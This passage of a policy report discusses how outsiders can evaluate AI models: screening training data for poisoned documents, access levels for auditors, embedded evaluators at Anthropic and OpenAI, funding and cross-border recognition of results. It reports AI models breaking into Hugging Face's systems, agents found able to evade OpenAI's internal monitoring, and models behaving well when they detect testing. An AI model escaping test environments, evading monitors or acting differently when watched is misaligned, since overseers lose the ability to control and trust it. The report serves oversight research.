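With a fully open model, an inspector can also look for the documents that planted the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for suspicious content. Five of the seven conversations it rated most suspicious were poisoned when one in eight of the training conversations was poisoned, compared with one of the three it rated most suspicious when about one in 32 was.

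Finding 250 poisoned documents in a full training set is much harder, but by the same formula it may be feasible. For the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, an inspector would need to screen about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned one, assuming all documents are about the same length. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, this would cost about $3,000. But the sample would contain only about three poisoned documents on average, and if the screening model wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, people would have to check about 1,900 false alarms. Attackers may also be able to plant a behaviour using documents that each look harmless.

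### What only the developer can show

Using a model doesn't change its weights, so a downloaded copy contains no trace of what the model has done elsewhere. If GLM-5.2 had broken out of a test environment at Zhipu, the published file would look the same. An inspector would need Zhipu's logs to find out.

A closed developer can show an inspector those logs without publishing anything. It can also show which versions of a model it rejected, what its staff use unreleased models for, and how often its monitoring systems raise an alarm. These records matter most for the strongest models, which companies may use internally for months before releasing them. Inspecting a published model may reveal nothing about a stronger one that its developer has not released.

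But developers of closed models decide how much outsiders can see. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could still learn things about the break-in that they couldn't have learned by downloading the model. If they had also had the weights, they could have rerun the model in a copy of the test environment to see how readily it broke out again.

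Inspectors learn most when they have access to both a model's weights and its developer's records. A developer that publishes its weights can show inspectors its records in confidence, and a government that pays for an open model could make this a condition of funding. Zhipu could share its records voluntarily. Its training logs and chip purchase records would probably show whether it used only Huawei chips, and its records of where the training data came from might settle whether it distilled another model.

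## How to build independent evaluation across borders

Anyone can download an open model's weights, but an evaluator who also wants the developer's records needs the developer's consent and usually has to accept limits on what they can publish. Evaluators also need funding. Governments and companies have tried several ways of arranging access and funding, and each leaves the evaluator dependent on someone.

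### What evaluators need

How much access evaluators need depends on what they want to know. Goyal and colleagues had an auditor estimate how differently small models treated two groups of people. Asking 100 questions instead of 4 generally cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the models cut it by only 1 to 3.

The result was very different in a second experiment, where the developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many questions they asked. Seeing the raw score behind each answer raised the auditor's average result from 50% to about 58%, and seeing the model's internal layers as well raised it to about 69%. Asking more than about 100 questions per model added little. Language models are far more complicated than the models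 tested, but an auditor who suspects a developer of tampering should probably ask for more access before asking for more time.

A law that gives auditors the same level of access to every model could give them too little access to some. When Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on only the text of a model's answers, the detectors scored 91% on Google's Gemma and 78% on a Mistral model. Full access raised the scores by 8 points for Gemma and 21 for Mistral.

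Brundage and colleagues set out what auditors would need at each of their four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time | Access | What the audit can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Catch some honest mistakes about that system |
| 2 | Months at least | Part of the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Catch more mistakes, including in how the company is run |
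| 3 | Several years | All models in full, and any area that worries the auditor | Catch subtler errors and some deception |
| 4 | Continuous | All systems, hardware and decision-making | Rule out serious deception |

In January, they expected the second level to become feasible by mid-2026 if auditors and companies invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They call the fourth level, which nobody can achieve yet, "treaty-grade". A US–China agreement to pause large training runs would presumably need something like it.

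An audit can be right about one model and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer whose public service is well protected but whose stored weights are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without filters. Auditors might also test the flagship product while staff use an internal version with fewer limits. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, made an early attempt to assess whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined whether the AI agents working inside several developers had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without anyone's knowledge.

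People who can do this work are expensive to hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* notes that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. Fist (2025), testifying to Congress for the Institute for Progress, said that the people who build and test leading models are often in their 20s, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. Fist thought NIST could recruit them because it has flexible hiring rules and relatively high pay, but the Federation thinks federal rules still slow recruitment there and limit pay. Both could be right, because NIST could pay well for a government agency and still lose most candidates to Anthropic.

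The Federation estimates that computing costs only millions of dollars a year, because evaluators can experiment on models that someone else has trained. The facilities they need depend on the test. Hacking tests need machines with no outside connection, as UK AISI learned from its experience with agents on the live internet. When the evidence is a company's trade secrets, evaluators usually work in the company's offices on its computers. This protects the secrets but could let the company see what the evaluators are examining.

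Evaluators also need legal protection. A tester who tries to make a model write malware may break the developer's terms of use and possibly an anti-hacking law. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for testers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but not for those who cause harm through carelessness.

Finally, evaluators need to hear about accidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's AI safety law didn't require OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. The law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

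### State institutes, laboratories and private auditors

State institutes can use classified information, which matters most in evaluating weapons risks, and they don't need the companies' money. Their funding has varied widely. Britain's institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, while Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024.

The main weakness of evaluation institutes is that they often need companies' consent to test models. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, presumably UK AISI. Three months earlier, UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. An institute that can't require access may therefore lose it just as a company's models become more dangerous. Institutes can test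 open models without permission after release, but they still need permission to test them beforehand.

The Federation proposes a different kind of public body for the United States, a federally funded research and development centre. The government pays for such a centre and a university or other outside organisation runs it, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. This lets the centre pay more than a government office can. The Federation describes two sizes:

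- A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year.
- A full laboratory, for which it gives the Software Engineering Institute as a comparison. That centre has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

The comparison implies a budget of about $186,000 per employee, which has to cover computing, offices and support as well as salaries. A laboratory with that budget couldn't match AI companies' pay for many of its staff, so it would do better to hire fewer people and pay them more.

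The laboratory would also take a while to open, since recent centres took about 18 months to set up after they were first announced. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a hacking skill that only closed models had at the announcement would have been freely available for about a year by the time the laboratory opened. Expanding CAISI would be quicker, and the Federation supports doing both.

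A foreign government might not trust the laboratory much more than it trusts CAISI, because the Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory, whose tasks would include supporting American AI exports as well as finding security problems in foreign models. Separating those tasks would make its findings more credible abroad. Commerce would also need to avoid interfering in the laboratory's work. The Federation reports that when the Department of Energy tightened oversight of its own centres, people complained of micromanagement.

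Private auditors could grow faster than either kind of public body, because each new client brings its own fee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is already working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio. To keep auditing from becoming box-ticking, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The government would approve its standards. They also want public buyers to require audits, especially in health and defence.

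That would create demand without a new law. A law would reach more companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House on July 23, includes audit requirements for frontier developers. But private auditors have a reason to please whoever hires them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the newest arrangement, outside evaluators work in the developer's offices while it is still building its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while staff use the model internally. A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo, a testing organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, says the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development and that testing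 the finished model couldn't have caught it.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work. But there is good evidence that a small team can find important problems this way. In October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent inside OpenAI to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Nobody could have discovered this by downloading weights. OpenAI has since started monitoring those runs for its strongest models.

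Anthropic announced its own arrangement on October 15, giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and can legally demand documents, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

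In its first major report under the arrangement, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or only about half a year's work for one person. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

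METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

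Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under stricter terms that let Anthropic veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but METR had seen only the company's internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access handle more confidential information, so the public may see a smaller share of the evidence even as the conclusions become better founded.

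METR has also used its access to disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the company's models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows them to publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The assessors' fullest accounts of their terms are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

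| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
| Subject | How far AI speeds up research | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Company's control over the report | Can redact any non-public information | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
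| Can the evaluator say how this affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Transluce will study at least one such model, and Apollo thinks some of the worst risks may arise in internal use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent, but not to any government.

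OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which should discourage unreasonable refusals. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

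These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's work at Anthropic seems to have reached parts of the second level, while a six-week review of selected tests is closer to the first.

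Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's. Its interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, will mainly help OpenAI's staff make safety improvements, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a foreign ministry shouldn't treat it as an independent evaluation.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop publication

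METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot either. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason not to annoy the developer. Someone also has to fund the work, and donors may not want to pay for audits of every developer indefinitely.

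Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) points out that AI companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. The rule is sensible, but the company also decides who meets it.

A case from food safety shows the risk of this arrangement. In 2008 an auditor hired by the Peanut Corporation of America rated its plant in Georgia "superior". Within a year, products from the plant had caused a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths.

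Some of the best evidence on how to make evaluation independent comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, and checking a smokestack is far easier than checking an AI company. The results are still a strong reason not to let AI companies choose their own evaluators.

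For AI, the central pool could come from a levy on developers. American finance has a precedent in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The board inspects auditors and gets most of its money from fees on listed companies. If the AI companies selling in a country had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.13% would raise $130 million, enough for the Federation's larger laboratory. A levy on revenue would cost a nonprofit like the Allen Institute almost nothing, while one based on the size of the model could discourage it from publishing. But a company giving away a dangerous model might also pay very little, so the pool should fund tests according to risk, regardless of who paid in.

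A regulator could then assign evaluators from an accredited list. This would stop a company from choosing a lenient one, but it would give the regulator a way to harass a company it disliked. Choosing at random among those with the right skills would limit both problems. But a random draw is a weak safeguard if the list is too short, for example if only three organisations can assess biological risks and two have recently worked for the developer.

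Rotation makes evaluators less likely to become too friendly with the people they examine, but each new team has to learn how the company works. If that takes three months, a company that changes evaluators every year loses a quarter of each evaluator's time, while one that changes every five years loses 5%. American law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to change after five years, but the audit firm can stay. AI evaluators could do the same with shorter terms, since there are still so few of them.

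Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. This restriction is reasonable for individuals, but extending it to whole organisations would prevent METR from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and worsen the shortage of evaluators.

The hardest question to settle is what evaluators can publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies' reason for wanting control is at least partly legitimate, because details of how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence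 of risk.

A better arrangement would let someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions. The company could have 30 days to mark what it considers secret and explain why, and a regulator that has staff with security clearance could then decide. The regulator would also get the full report. Publication could be delayed longer to let the company fix security holes, but not to spare it embarrassment. If the regulator is part of a government that also funds the model, a court or an independent panel should hear appeals.

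Governments that pay for open models don't have to wait for a cross-border evaluation system. They can put evaluators' right to publish in the funding contract. Once the weights are public, evaluators can test them without anyone's permission. METR assessed models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team in June 2025 without either company's involvement.

### Joint tests and shared tools

National institutes already cooperate through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China.

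In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 for the network's first joint test. A later exercise tested open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Open models suit joint testing because every institute can run an identical copy.

Institutes can also share software. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations, so a new institute doesn't have to write everything itself. Shared software makes results easier to compare and reproduce, but it can also spread mistakes. If two institutes each have a 30% chance of missing a hidden fault and their methods are independent, they will both miss it 9% of the time. If they use the same questions and scoring program, the figure could be close to 30%. Institutes should therefore share the basic software and some of the tests, while each keeps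 some tests of its own private.

### Recognising each other's results

Mutual recognition would go further, with one country accepting another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The EU and the United States already do this with many inspections of medicine factories. If 20 governments each tested the same five models at $500,000 a test, they would spend $50 million in total. The cost would fall to $5 million if two institutes tested each model and the other governments accepted their results.

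Accepting results doesn't mean accepting another government's decision. Japan and Brazil could agree that a model solved 38 of 100 laboratory problems after modification but disagree on whether that is too many. An agreement would need to cover at least:

- a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, so that a buyer can confirm it has the same file
- the settings, the tools and the effort testers put into removing safeguards
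- a date after which the results need repeating
- regular checks of each institute's competence

The network could send every institute the same small models with planted faults and publish how many each institute found. An institute in Nairobi could then earn recognition through its results, regardless of its budget. Governments should begin with open models because a sceptical country can repeat a few of the tests before accepting the remaining results.

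Recognizing an evaluation is of little use if nobody can act on its findings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked at rules in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by its definition. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

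Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation of models that pose systemic risk, including those released under an open licence. It also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. UK AISI lacks powers of this kind. However, Schwab and colleagues cite the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays and political pressure have weakened the Act.

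Other governments may get less from European enforcement than they hope. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give its full documentation only to European customers. Governments could respond by requiring developers to hand over any evaluation they have already given the EU. This would add very little work for developers, though they might object to sharing secrets with 20 governments instead of one.

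Most countries could also use regulators they already have. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies involved in governing these models had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and that legal duties mostly fall on those who buy or use AI. A bank regulator could require banks to use only models with recent results from a recognised institute. A health ministry could put the same condition in its contracts without needing power over developers such as Moonshot or Meta.

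### Countries without evaluators

A country with no evaluation institute can rely on others to test models for dangerous abilities, which are much the same everywhere, but foreign testers may know little about its languages or hospitals. A team of five could do this local testing. At an assumed $100,000 a person, plus $280,000 a year for an eight-chip server, the total would be less than $800,000 a year. The server could run most open models, though not Kimi K3.1 Pro at full size. Larger institutes could lend staff for the first year, and neighbours with a common language could share a team.

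Kenya, a founding member of the network, may need this capacity soon. Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding developer obligations in their sample. A law that requires developers to submit test results won't achieve much if nobody in the government can judge the quality of the tests.

Governments that promote their own models abroad have a reason to pay for such teams, since buyers are more likely to trust a model their own experts have tested. But a Kenyan team funded entirely by Washington or Beijing would have a conflict of interest, like an auditor hired by the company it audits. Donors could instead pay into a common fund that guarantees several years of support and lets the team choose which models to test and publish its findings. The team could then test American and Chinese models with the same questions in Swahili.
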